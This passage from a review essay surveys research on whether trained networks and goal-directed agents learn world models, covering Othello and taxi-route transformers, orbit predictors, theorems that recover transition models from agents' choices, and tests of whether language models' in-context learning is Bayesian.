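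Legal next moves are weak evidence of a world model. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect-4 with columns 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that chose columns at random, without tracking the discs on the board, would still make legal moves in more than 99 per cent of positions.

They based a stricter test on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about machines with a finite number of states. It implies that two histories lead to the same state only if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. The state is the deterministic counterpart of a belief state. The test has two parts:

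- **Compression** checks whether the network treats two routes to the same intersection alike when the destination is also the same. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations from the network after one route and checked that every turn had a probability above 1 per cent after the other. A single failure meant that the pair failed.
- **Distinction** checks whether the network allows the right continuations when two routes lead to different states. The table gives recall, the share of distinguishing continuations that the network recognises.

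| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| shortest, with altered distances | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With continuations of only one turn, the random-walk network would have scored 100 per cent for compression.

Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from 6,400 of each network's routes, adding a false street only where a route could not otherwise continue. The random-walk network's map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. Random errors alone do not explain this, because when the team inserted errors at the same rate into correct routes, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

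The same weakness appeared when the team forced detours by replacing some turns with the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability. With 1 per cent of turns replaced, the shortest-route network's share of valid routes fell from 99 to 66 per cent, and with 10 per cent replaced it fell to 6 per cent. For the random-walk network, 93 per cent of routes were still valid when half the turns were replaced, and 51 per cent when three quarters were.

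The same tests gave a very different result for Othello. A network trained on tournament games scored 0.00 for compression, while one trained on random legal games, as the network in the heuristics report was, scored 0.98. This second network also played almost perfectly after detours. A network can therefore compute with narrow rules and still treat equivalent histories alike.

### A good map and a lost driver

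Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk taxi network and found a good map. They averaged the network's activations at each intersection to get a direction representing it. With these directions, they could identify the taxi's position at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

They then subtracted the direction for the taxi's actual position and added the direction for another intersection, one move from the destination. For 94 per cent of the intersections they tested, the network chose the correct move for the new position in more than half of the trials. The map also contained most of the streets. When they added the direction for an intersection and fed in a turn, the direction for the correct next intersection grew most for 77 per cent of streets.

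Beckmann and colleagues traced the errors behind the impossible map to superposition, the storage of many features in overlapping directions. The directions for about 4,500 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so when the signal for the current position is weak, noise can make the signal for a different intersection stronger. The journeys that Vafa and colleagues used to draw the map typically needed at least 32 moves, compared with 9 in training, and the signal weakened late in long rides when the destination was still far away.

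In the compression test, both routes led the network to the correct shared intersection in all 146 pairs examined, including 94 that failed the test. The errors arose later, during the continuations. When Beckmann and colleagues kept reinforcing the correct position, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports their explanation, but much of the shortfall remains.

Their defence covers only the random-walk network. In the shortest-route network, they could reliably identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections. A network can thus score low on the equivalent-histories test because its map is poor or because it loses track of its position on a good map, and its behaviour alone isn't enough to tell which.

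### Accurate orbits and strange forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the law behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' next positions had an R² above 0.9999. According to Newton's law of gravitation, the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and the distance between them:

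F ∝ m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to output this force, then used a program to search for the formula that best fit its outputs. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. When they instead gave a simple model the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

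The network's formula was wrong even though its further training included two force values from each test system, which is enough to determine the product of the masses. The path alone cannot reveal the size of the force, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. The team also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was still wrong.

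This method measures what a network learns easily from a few new examples, which Vafa and colleagues call its inductive bias, whereas a probe measures what the network's current states contain. The distinction matters for Othello too, where the method found little bias towards the true board. The networks tended to treat different boards with the same legal next moves alike. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping of intersections in the taxi network, but there it was useful, because a taxi that mistakes one intersection for another with the same exits will still make a legal turn.

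Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the orbit network failed partly because of how its input was encoded. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with no indication that neighbouring tokens meant neighbouring places. It learned only an imprecise map of space, with an R² of 0.86, which is a poor basis for calculating distances. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on continuous coordinates, adding some noise to prevent errors from building up.

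These networks learned different things depending on how many previous positions they were given. With 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the first kind of model Keplerian, after Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, and the second Newtonian, after Newton, who explained them by the force of gravity. The Keplerian networks predicted long stretches of orbit more accurately.

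An elliptical orbit follows from Newton's law, so the two models make the same predictions for any single planet and sun, even though their latent variables differ. Their predictions would diverge if there were a second star, because a model built on forces could add the new force, while one built on ellipses would have no shape to fit. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian model to work better in unfamiliar cases, but they present this as speculation. Every sun in their data had the same strength, so the force was a fixed function of a position that all the networks received. They also relied on probes, which show that the force was easier to read from the short-context networks but not whether those networks used it.

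### Implementation or replacement

The narrow rules in Othello-GPT may be how it implements a model of the board, or it may have the rules instead of a model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition that helps to decide. They give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into motor commands. The network uses a world model if its calculation passes through an intermediate state that matches a simplified description of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan, and if that state is enough to determine the commands. They also exclude cases where the match is a trivial result of the data or the task.

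By this definition, Othello-GPT has a world model. It computes a representation of the board from the moves and uses it to predict the next move. Changing that representation changes the prediction, and the colours of the discs are not trivial to compute. The definition allows the computation of the board to be long and inelegant. A transformer trained on Sudoku provides similar evidence. According to *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), it represents the puzzle's rules through local checkers that operate on an internal state organised around the groups of cells the rules apply to.

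The other reading is that a network has learned rules of thumb that stand in for a world model. This fits the shortest-route taxi network, which finds excellent routes but has no reliable record of most intersections and goes wrong after a few detours. It also fits the Othello network trained on tournament games. In practice, the two readings differ in unusual situations, where the rules will have gaps. Much the same choice arises with shortcuts in animals and people, whose rules of thumb may be approximations forced on them by limited resources.

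Many of Othello-GPT's heuristics produce its representation of the board, which also complicates Duleba's description of heuristics as layered on top of a world model. Errors in these heuristics are part of how the model computes that representation, so researchers cannot set them aside to find a cleaner model underneath. The definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose also leaves out the effects of actions, so it doesn't cover everything Duleba expects of an agent's model.

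### More training and larger networks

If rules of thumb are only an early stage of learning, more training might turn them into a compact model. The taxi networks provide some support for this. Beckmann and colleagues followed one during training and found that it learned which moves were legal, and the rough direction of the destination, before it could reliably tell intersections apart. It seems to have first grouped intersections with the same exits, and then separated the intersections within each group.

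In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a standard transformer on the random walks for six passes through the data, instead of the original study's one. It scored 0.65 for compression, up from 0.50, and 85 per cent of its routes were valid when random detours replaced three quarters of the turns, up from 74 per cent. They then trained a second transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. In theory, a network that does both perfectly must carry a full belief state. This one scored 0.71 for compression, and 95 per cent of its routes were valid with detours. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression from predicting several turns at once, but Teoh and colleagues found no such gain.

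Network size seems to matter less. Beckmann and colleagues found that a network with layers about a quarter as wide completed 77.5 per cent of its detour journeys, while the large one completed 63.1 per cent. Training on random walks instead of shortest routes made much more difference than size or training method. For orbits, Liu and colleagues found that more data improved the map of space with diminishing returns, but using fewer, larger position tokens helped far more.

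Varied training data is not always enough, however. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes an adversary that chooses legal chess moves to lead a network into making an illegal one. Networks trained on a range of datasets with several methods were all unreliable. None of these studies found narrow rules being replaced by a single short algorithm.

### Changing a square and changing a rule

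How closely the networks' behaviour matches the real system depends on how far ahead they are tested. All the taxi networks match the true map when tested on the next turn, but only the Othello network trained on random games also does well over long continuations.

As evidence of a state match, the random-game Othello network and the random-walk taxi network have internal states that map to the right board or intersection, and changing those states changes the predictions accordingly. There are no intermediate probabilities to check. Othello-GPT spreads its predictions evenly over the legal moves because the moves in its training games were chosen at random. Even an observer who knew the board perfectly would do the same.

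The evidence for separable parts is stronger for states than for rules. An experimenter can change a square on a network's internal board or move the taxi to another intersection on its internal map. The taxi network also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, which represents the direction of the destination. Removing it leaves the turns legal but makes distant destinations much harder to reach, so the compass is at least partly separate from the map.

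Changing a rule of the world would take more work. In an ordinary Othello program, a programmer could remove diagonal captures by deleting the diagonals from a list of directions. In Othello-GPT, 364 of the 1,036 patterns that make moves legal are diagonal, and the experimenter would have to find and disable the neurons for all of them, along with the rules that recolour discs on diagonals. When Singh and colleagues switched off neurons, they rarely eliminated even a single move, so this edit would probably leave many diagonal captures in place.

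## Agents that pursue goals: recovering a model from choices alone

The taxi and orbit networks learned to continue sequences, but Duleba's claim is about agents, which choose actions to bring about outcomes. An agent's policy is the rule that determines its action in each situation. Several theorems show that any policy that succeeds at enough tasks must contain information about the environment, however the agent works internally. Some of the proofs give a procedure for extracting this information from the agent's choices.

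### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) studies regulators, which keep an outcome steady despite disturbances. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives the example of a thermostat that measures changes in the outside temperature and adjusts the heating to cancel their effect. Conant and Ashby claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it regulates.

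Their proof shows much less, as Wentworth (2021) explains in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. The proof assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, and shows only that the regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. A device that copies its input to its output meets this condition, however complex the system. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that defining a model this permissively provides no evidence that agents need internal models. On Thobani's account, a model must make predictions that represent variables in the system, and the agent must be able to use those predictions to guide its behaviour.

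Wentworth repaired the theorem by adding memory. The agent receives some data, stores part of it, and later receives more data that determines which decision it faces. Suppose the first data is about tomorrow's weather, and the agent will later be able to buy a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. At a price of 50p, the agent should buy whether it puts the chance of rain at 60 or 70 per cent. At 65p, it should buy only if it puts the chance at 70 per cent. If any price might come up, its memory has to distinguish every probability from every other. If it also stores as little as possible while still deciding optimally, what it stores must correspond one-to-one with the Bayesian posterior. The limit on memory is needed because an agent with spare memory could keep the raw data instead.

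### Adapting to a changed environment

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) requires an agent to be robust rather than to have a small memory. The agent makes one decision, and its reward depends on that decision and on variables in a causal Bayesian network. Many interventions on the network are possible, such as fixing a variable or choosing at random between several changes with known probabilities. The agent knows which intervention has taken place. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent decides optimally after every such intervention, its decisions determine the graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the reward, directly or indirectly.

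The theorem assumes that the decision affects the reward but not the environment, so it covers classification but not navigation. It also assumes that the best decision depends on the probabilities, that the reward function is known, and that the network includes all common causes. It has rare exceptions, such as a variable that changes the spread of the reward but never its average. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to decisions that do affect the environment.

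The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent wins a prize for predicting whether the alarm in the burglary example will sound, and can see none of the three variables. An experimenter announces that, with probability *m*, there will be a burglary and no earthquake, and that otherwise the alarm will be disconnected. The alarm then sounds with probability 0.94*m*, so the best prediction changes from silence to an alarm when *m* reaches 0.532. An observer who knows only this switching point can calculate 0.5 ÷ 0.532 = 0.94, an entry in the alarm's table. The observer can calculate the other entries from other mixtures, and can also find the arrows, because forcing a variable to a new value moves the switching point only if that variable affects the alarm.

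If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities are roughly proportional to the shortfall, and the recovered graph may be missing weak arrows. Even so, the method can determine the direction of arrows, which the training data in Mohammadpour and Franke's task could not. But an agent that responds correctly to every announced intervention is already answering causal questions. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) acknowledges that assuming good decisions under interventions amounts to assuming a causal model from the start. Its own theorem assumes only that an agent can achieve many goals in one unchanging environment.

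### What counts as a goal

The environment in this theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see the current one. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with a fixed probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*). The agent has at least two actions and can eventually reach any state from any other.

The simplest goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal puts several of these in order, and a composite goal allows a choice between sequences. For example, a robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence, which is three in this example.

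The agent accepts any goal up to depth *n* as an instruction. It has a maximum failure rate of δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can then use the agent's policy to estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a true probability of 0.7 and a perfect agent, this limit is 0.145 at depth 21 and 0.046 at depth 201. With a failure rate of 20 per cent, the limit at depth 201 rises only to 0.051. The recovered model therefore becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. This resembles Duleba's expectation that a Bayesian translation would fit better for agents with more resources.

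### Offering pairs of goals

Suppose that a robot is pushing a stiff door that opens with probability 0.7 and closes again after each attempt. A researcher gives the robot a composite goal with two options:

- raise its left arm, then push the door ten times and have it open at most *k* times
- raise its right arm, then push the door ten times and have it open more than *k* times

The robot commits to one option by raising an arm. This first action shows the researcher which outcome the robot treats as more likely, without the need to watch any of the ten attempts. With *k* = 0, the second option is almost certain to succeed. As *k* increases, the first option becomes easier and the second harder.

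| *k* | At most *k* openings | More than *k* openings | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right arm |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right arm |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left arm |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left arm |

The robot switches arms at *k* = 7. The algorithm subtracts 0.5 from 7 and divides by the 10 attempts, which gives an estimate of 0.65. A perfect agent would switch at 7 for any true probability between about 0.645 and 0.741, so ten attempts cannot determine the probability more precisely. With 100 attempts, the robot would switch at 70, and the range would narrow to between 0.694 and 0.704. The goal with ten attempts has a depth of 21, because each attempt involves two subgoals and raising an arm adds one more. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and possible next state gives the whole transition model.

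The robot doesn't have to be perfect. At *k* = 7, the worse option is 62 per cent as likely to succeed as the better one, so a robot with a failure rate below 38 per cent cannot choose it. It cannot choose the worse option at *k* = 6 either, so it must still switch at 7. A robot with a failure rate of 50 per cent could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

### Agents with narrower aims

The theorem does not extend to agents that look only one step ahead. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to succeed. Suppose pushing and pulling are equally likely to open the door. An agent that only has to open it at the next step can choose either action, whether that probability is 0.1 or 0.9. Richens and colleagues use environments of this kind to prove that the choices of an optimal one-step agent place no limits on any transition probability.

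An agent that plans ahead for a single purpose falls in between. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, study such an agent, which maximises one reward function over time. If all possible environments are equally likely beforehand, the agent's optimal policy provides exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment, where *n* is now the number of states and *m* the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, whereas a full description of the transitions requires 1,900 probabilities. The result holds for any reward function that varies between states.

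Agents with a moderate range of goals may need only a partial world model. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that agents that can carry out language instructions must have predictive models of the states and actions relevant to those instructions. In tabletop robotics tasks, agents using these partial models had fewer options to search and earned higher rewards than agents using full models.

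### Recovering models in practice

Richens and colleagues tested extraction in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using a simpler procedure. For the door, this procedure would compare ten openings in a row with *k* failures in a row. Ten openings have probability 0.7¹⁰ = 0.028, two failures have probability 0.09, and three have 0.027. The robot would therefore switch to the openings at three failures, giving an estimate of 0.72.

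For goals with a depth setting of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as the agents' training increased from 500 to 10,000 random steps. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the errors were still small when the agents did well on average. Richens and colleagues had built these agents to learn a transition model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model from choices, but not that agents develop a model when they aren't built to learn one.

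Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, provide better evidence on that question. They studied agents that learn Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. Training adjusts these values without building a transition model. In a maze with one goal, the values may reveal only the distance to the goal, in which case they cannot distinguish between two squares at the same distance. Values for a second goal can distinguish the squares if one is nearer to it.

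Letcher and colleagues' method, P-learning, starts with a candidate transition model and adjusts the model until it is consistent with the agent's Q-values for all its goals. They applied it to an agent that had learned to control a simulated robot arm using only four goals, all involving position. The recovered model was accurate enough to train a new policy that also reached target velocities almost optimally. More successful agents had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98. This is strong evidence that the Q-values contain much information about the environment. However, P-learning needs access to those values, not just the agent's choices. The new policy planned with the recovered model, and there is no evidence that the original agent could do so.

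### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem of Richens and colleagues requires an agent that never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to random policies with failure rates below 50 per cent. The limit makes sense because a robot that knows nothing about the door can toss a coin to decide which arm to raise, then carry out the chosen option properly. It will succeed half the time, so its failure rate is never above 50 per cent.

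*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent performs well on average over a set of goals, and allows its choices to be random. When the agent cannot see the full state, different hidden processes may produce the same observations, so its choices may not determine the true transition probabilities. Cifuentes also considers hidden states but, according to Nayebi, assumes that the goals themselves are fully observed. Nayebi instead proves that a successful agent's memory must distinguish between histories that imply clearly different predictions.

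Yamin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for agents that must work out which of several environments they are in. For example, two buildings might have identical junctions, with the exit to the left in one and to the right in the other. An agent that reliably finds the exit in both must have a different memory in each building when it reaches the junction. If the agent's memory also contains enough information to predict the value of certain one-step test goals, an observer can reconstruct the local transition probabilities from that memory.

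Even a perfect transition model leaves some causal questions open. If each of two treatments cures half of all patients, the model doesn't show whether a patient cured by one would also have recovered with the other. Nayebi proves that such counterfactuals can't be recovered in general. The model also can't always determine the causal arrows between parts of the state that change together. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than achieving new goals.

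### A table of responses would pass

None of the theorems about choices shows that an agent stores transition probabilities or uses them to predict anything. A robot could answer the questions about the door with a list of eleven entries, one for each *k* from 0 to 10. The first seven would specify the right arm and the last four the left. Anyone could work out from this list that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time, but no entry is a probability. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem shows only that a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent plans with it.

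A LessWrong post, *What Environment Properties Select Agents for World Modeling*, calls agents whose policies are fixed before deployment "glorified look-up tables". Cifuentes points out that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so a table covering all deep goals would soon be too large for any physical agent. A general agent must therefore produce its answers from something more compact, such as a transition model with a planning procedure, or perhaps a large collection of heuristics like those in Othello-GPT. But the theorem also applies to agents that can achieve only the small set of goals needed for extraction, and a table could cover those.

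### Beliefs and preferences

Even when an agent has beliefs, it is difficult to infer them from its behaviour. Suppose someone carries an umbrella, and the inconvenience is a loss of 1 unit. They may think there is a 20 per cent chance of rain and that getting wet would be a loss of 6, or a 60 per cent chance of rain and a loss of 2. Either way, the expected loss from leaving the umbrella at home is 1.2. Varying the inconvenience doesn't distinguish the two cases, because in both they should carry the umbrella if the inconvenience is less than 1.2 and leave it if it is more. We can infer the product of the probability and the loss from their choices, but not either number separately.

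Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, from the 1940s, shows how widely Bayesian descriptions of behaviour apply. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. When the number of possible states is finite, every admissible rule minimises the expected loss for some prior. But that prior depends on the losses, which the theorem takes as given. Tripling all the losses in rainy weather, for example, has the same effect on choices as tripling the prior odds of rain. An observer who doesn't know an agent's losses therefore cannot tell which prior fits its choices, or whether the agent has a prior at all.

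The ambiguity is worse if the agent may be irrational. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), divide a policy into a reward function and a planner that turns rewards into actions. The person with the umbrella may be a good planner who wants to stay dry, or someone who wants to get wet and always chooses the worst action for getting wet. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not resolve the ambiguity, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. An observer has to make assumptions about how the agent's behaviour relates to its preferences.

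The pairs of goals avoid much of this ambiguity because the researcher chooses the goal. Both options count as the same success, so the value of success cancels out and only the probabilities matter. In the umbrella example, a researcher could offer the same prize for correctly predicting rain or dry weather. Someone who thought the chance of rain was 20 per cent would predict dry weather, and someone who thought it was 60 per cent would predict rain. The extreme pairs also provide a check on the planner, because a robot that always tried to fail would choose the impossible option, which requires the door to open more than ten times in ten attempts.

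This works only if the agent has no other preference between the options. Suppose the robot knows the door opens 70 per cent of the time but values success twice as much if it raises its left arm. At *k* = 6, it raises its left arm because 2 × 0.35 is greater than 0.65, so it switches one step early and the estimate falls to 0.55. If the researcher swapped the arms assigned to the two options, the robot would switch at 8 and the estimate would be 0.75, so comparing the two estimates would reveal the bias.

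In the theorem, the recovered probabilities describe the environment rather than the agent's beliefs about it, because the agent has to succeed in that environment. Richens and colleagues point out that the same algorithm would recover the agent's beliefs if the agent's choices were nearly optimal according to its own model, whether or not that model was correct. To use it this way, a researcher would have to assume that the agent had a model and acted on it.

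### Predicting an agent in a new situation

An observer who knows an agent's goal and has watched it succeed may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The AI knows the results of both treatments in ordinary patients. An observer wants to predict which treatment it would choose for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything about ordinary patients, including how blood pressure and outcomes vary together. The models' definitions imply the following chances of a good outcome.

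| Patients | Causal model | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | either | 40% | 60% |
| also taking the drug | first | 20% | 80% |
| also taking the drug | second | 80% | 40% |

An AI that acts on the first model would choose treatment 1 for the patients taking the drug, while one that acts on the second would choose treatment 0. The observer cannot tell which model the AI has. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact conditions under which an observer can rule out at least one decision. Ruling one out is generally easier when the intervention sets a value that was already common in the original environment.

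Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem is consistent with this limit, because it requires an agent's choices under many interventions, and the observer of the medical AI has seen only one environment. If the observer could ask the AI what it would do for patients taking the drug, they would learn something about its causal model, but they would no longer be predicting its answer from past behaviour.

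### What choices reveal about the mechanism

These theorems assume an exact or approximate behavioural match and work out its consequences. In their experiments, Richens and colleagues fixed the true transition probabilities in advance, and the probabilities recovered from the better-trained agents' choices came close to them. The behaviour of an agent that succeeds across many long-term goals must therefore depend in detail on the world's probabilities, which supports the first part of Duleba's claim.

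Results about memory are more relevant to a state match than results about choices in a fully visible environment, where the agent has no hidden state to infer. Nayebi and Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent's memories of two histories must differ when those histories call for different predictions or actions. A complete recording of the past would satisfy that requirement without any Bayesian updating. Only Wentworth's theorem leads to the posterior itself, and it requires optimal decisions and the smallest possible memory.

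The theorems provide no evidence that the agent has separable parts. The researcher can easily edit the recovered table of transition probabilities, but this changes nothing in the agent. If the door became stiffer and opened only 40 per cent of the time, an agent that planned with a stored probability would need one new number. The robot with the list would need new answers for *k* = 4, 5 and 6, and an agent with a larger list would also need new answers for every other goal whose best route depended on the door.

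## Large language models: do they update like Bayesians?

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Australia: Canberra, Brazil:", a good model continues with "Brasília". Researchers call this in-context learning, and it first drew wide attention with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the model uses the examples as evidence about a hidden variable, called a concept. Most documents keep to one subject and format, so a model that predicts text well has to infer the kind of document early on. In the prompt above, the first two examples fit a list of capitals and a list of largest cities equally well. "Canberra" rules out the second, because Australia's largest city is Sydney,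 and the model can then give "Brasília" a higher probability than "São Paulo".

Xie and colleagues built a small synthetic dataset with this structure and trained transformers and LSTMs on it. Both learned in context, but the order of the examples affected the results. Order should not matter if the examples are independent evidence about one concept.

### Inference learned in advance

A network can learn to give Bayesian answers without storing a prior. Suppose each training example uses a new coin, whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The network sees four tosses and predicts the fifth. Among training sequences with three heads in the first four tosses, the fifth is heads two thirds of the time, so predicting 2/3 minimises the network's error. This is also the Bayesian prediction for a uniform prior, (3 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2).

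The prior exists only in the choice of training coins. If half of them had been exactly fair, the best prediction would have been 0.57, and the usual way to get the network to give that answer would be to retrain it. This is amortised inference, in which the heavy computation is done once, during training, and each later prediction takes little. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the trained model does not apply Bayes' rule to an explicit prior.

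*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduced prior-data fitted networks, which are trained this way on purpose. They approximated the predictions of two standard kinds of Bayesian model orders of magnitude faster than the usual sampling methods. *Universal priors* (2026) found that a pretrained transformer came very close to an exact Bayesian estimator. Researchers now use such networks to fill in tables of data (*TabMosaic*, 2026). *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) trained a network only on synthetic sequences, so it can learn about natural language only from its context.

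The designers of these networks choose the prior, so they can check the answers. An ordinary language model's prior, if it has one, comes from the mixture of documents in its training data. Nobody can write that mixture down, so a test of such a model has to work for any prior.

### Predicting one's own predictions

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests language models using the martingale property. For repeated tosses of one coin, this property requires a Bayesian's current prediction to equal the average of the predictions they expect to make later. After three heads in four tosses, someone with a uniform prior predicts heads with probability 2/3. Another head would raise that probability to 5/7, and a tail would lower it to 4/7. Weighted by the current probabilities of heads and tails, these two predictions average to 2/3.

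| Fifth toss | Probability | Prediction for the sixth toss |
|---|---|---|
| heads | 2/3 | 5/7 |
| tails | 1/3 | 4/7 |

The average is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 14/21, which is again 2/3. A predictor that would move to 0.80 after heads and 0.55 after tails averages 0.72, so its probability of heads rises on average even without new data. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination, since a language model can produce it by conditioning on its own output.

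The test covers every prior because of a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. A sequence is exchangeable if its probability does not depend on the order of its items. De Finetti proved that a predictor that treats an infinite sequence of coin tosses as exchangeable makes the same predictions as a Bayesian with some prior over the coin's bias. Exchangeability implies the martingale property, so a predictor that fails the test does not predict like a Bayesian with any prior over the bias.

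Falck and colleagues gave models a series of outcomes, had them continue it many times, and checked whether the continuations drifted more than those of a reference Bayesian model would by chance. With 50 coin tosses in the prompt and continuations of 25, most models passed, but GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common with continuations of 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian predictions in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a task about symptoms and diseases in ordinary words.

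Researchers have run this test on few newer models. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the context with five answers drawn independently from the model removed most of the drift. A stable average is necessary for the martingale property but does not guarantee it.

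### Models that forget

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, used a different method and reached a more favourable conclusion. They read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly from open models of up to 12 billion parameters. Before any example tosses, every model gave heads a higher probability than tails. Telling the models how often the coin landed heads had little effect on those without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), which mostly stayed at 60 to 80 per cent heads whatever the stated bias. Example tosses worked better, with a marked improvement after only three, but even 100 did not make the models' probabilities fully accurate.

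Gupta and colleagues then changed the coin halfway through a series of 100 tosses, from 75 per cent heads to 25 per cent. They modelled the LLMs' predictions using two running counts, *a* for heads and *b* for tails, which are multiplied by a factor γ before each new toss is added. The predicted probability of heads is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). With γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating for a coin with a fixed bias. The best-fitting values of γ ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, with Llama-3.1-8B at 0.88.

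A factor of 0.31 makes the rule forget earlier tosses quickly. Starting with both counts at 1, it gives heads a probability of 0.31 after three heads followed by a tail, but 0.97 after a tail followed by three heads. The Bayesian answer for a fixed coin is 0.67 in both cases. The rule still passes the martingale test exactly, because each new prediction is a weighted average of the old prediction and the latest toss, and the toss's expected value under the rule is the old prediction. Passing the test is therefore much weaker evidence for Bayesian updating than failing it is against it.

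The fits are also weak evidence of a behavioural match, because Gupta and colleagues chose γ for each model after seeing its predictions. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) fixed the Bayesian model beforehand, with a uniform prior and no forgetting. Over 100 tosses, the predictions of seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to one half, and the larger models' often went too far towards 0 or 1.

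How much such errors matter depends on the purpose. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) measures how much they reduce predictive accuracy. After 256 coin outcomes, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions, slightly smoothed to avoid extreme values, had a log loss (a measure of prediction error) 0.020 bits per toss higher than the Bayesian predictions. Giving a probability of 58.5 per cent when the correct one is 66.7 per cent would increase the loss by about the same amount. Chlon and colleagues accept that sensitivity to order rules out exact Bayesian inference about a coin, but show that a model can be sensitive to order and still predict nearly as well as a Bayesian.

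### No Bayesian model, or a Bayesian model of text

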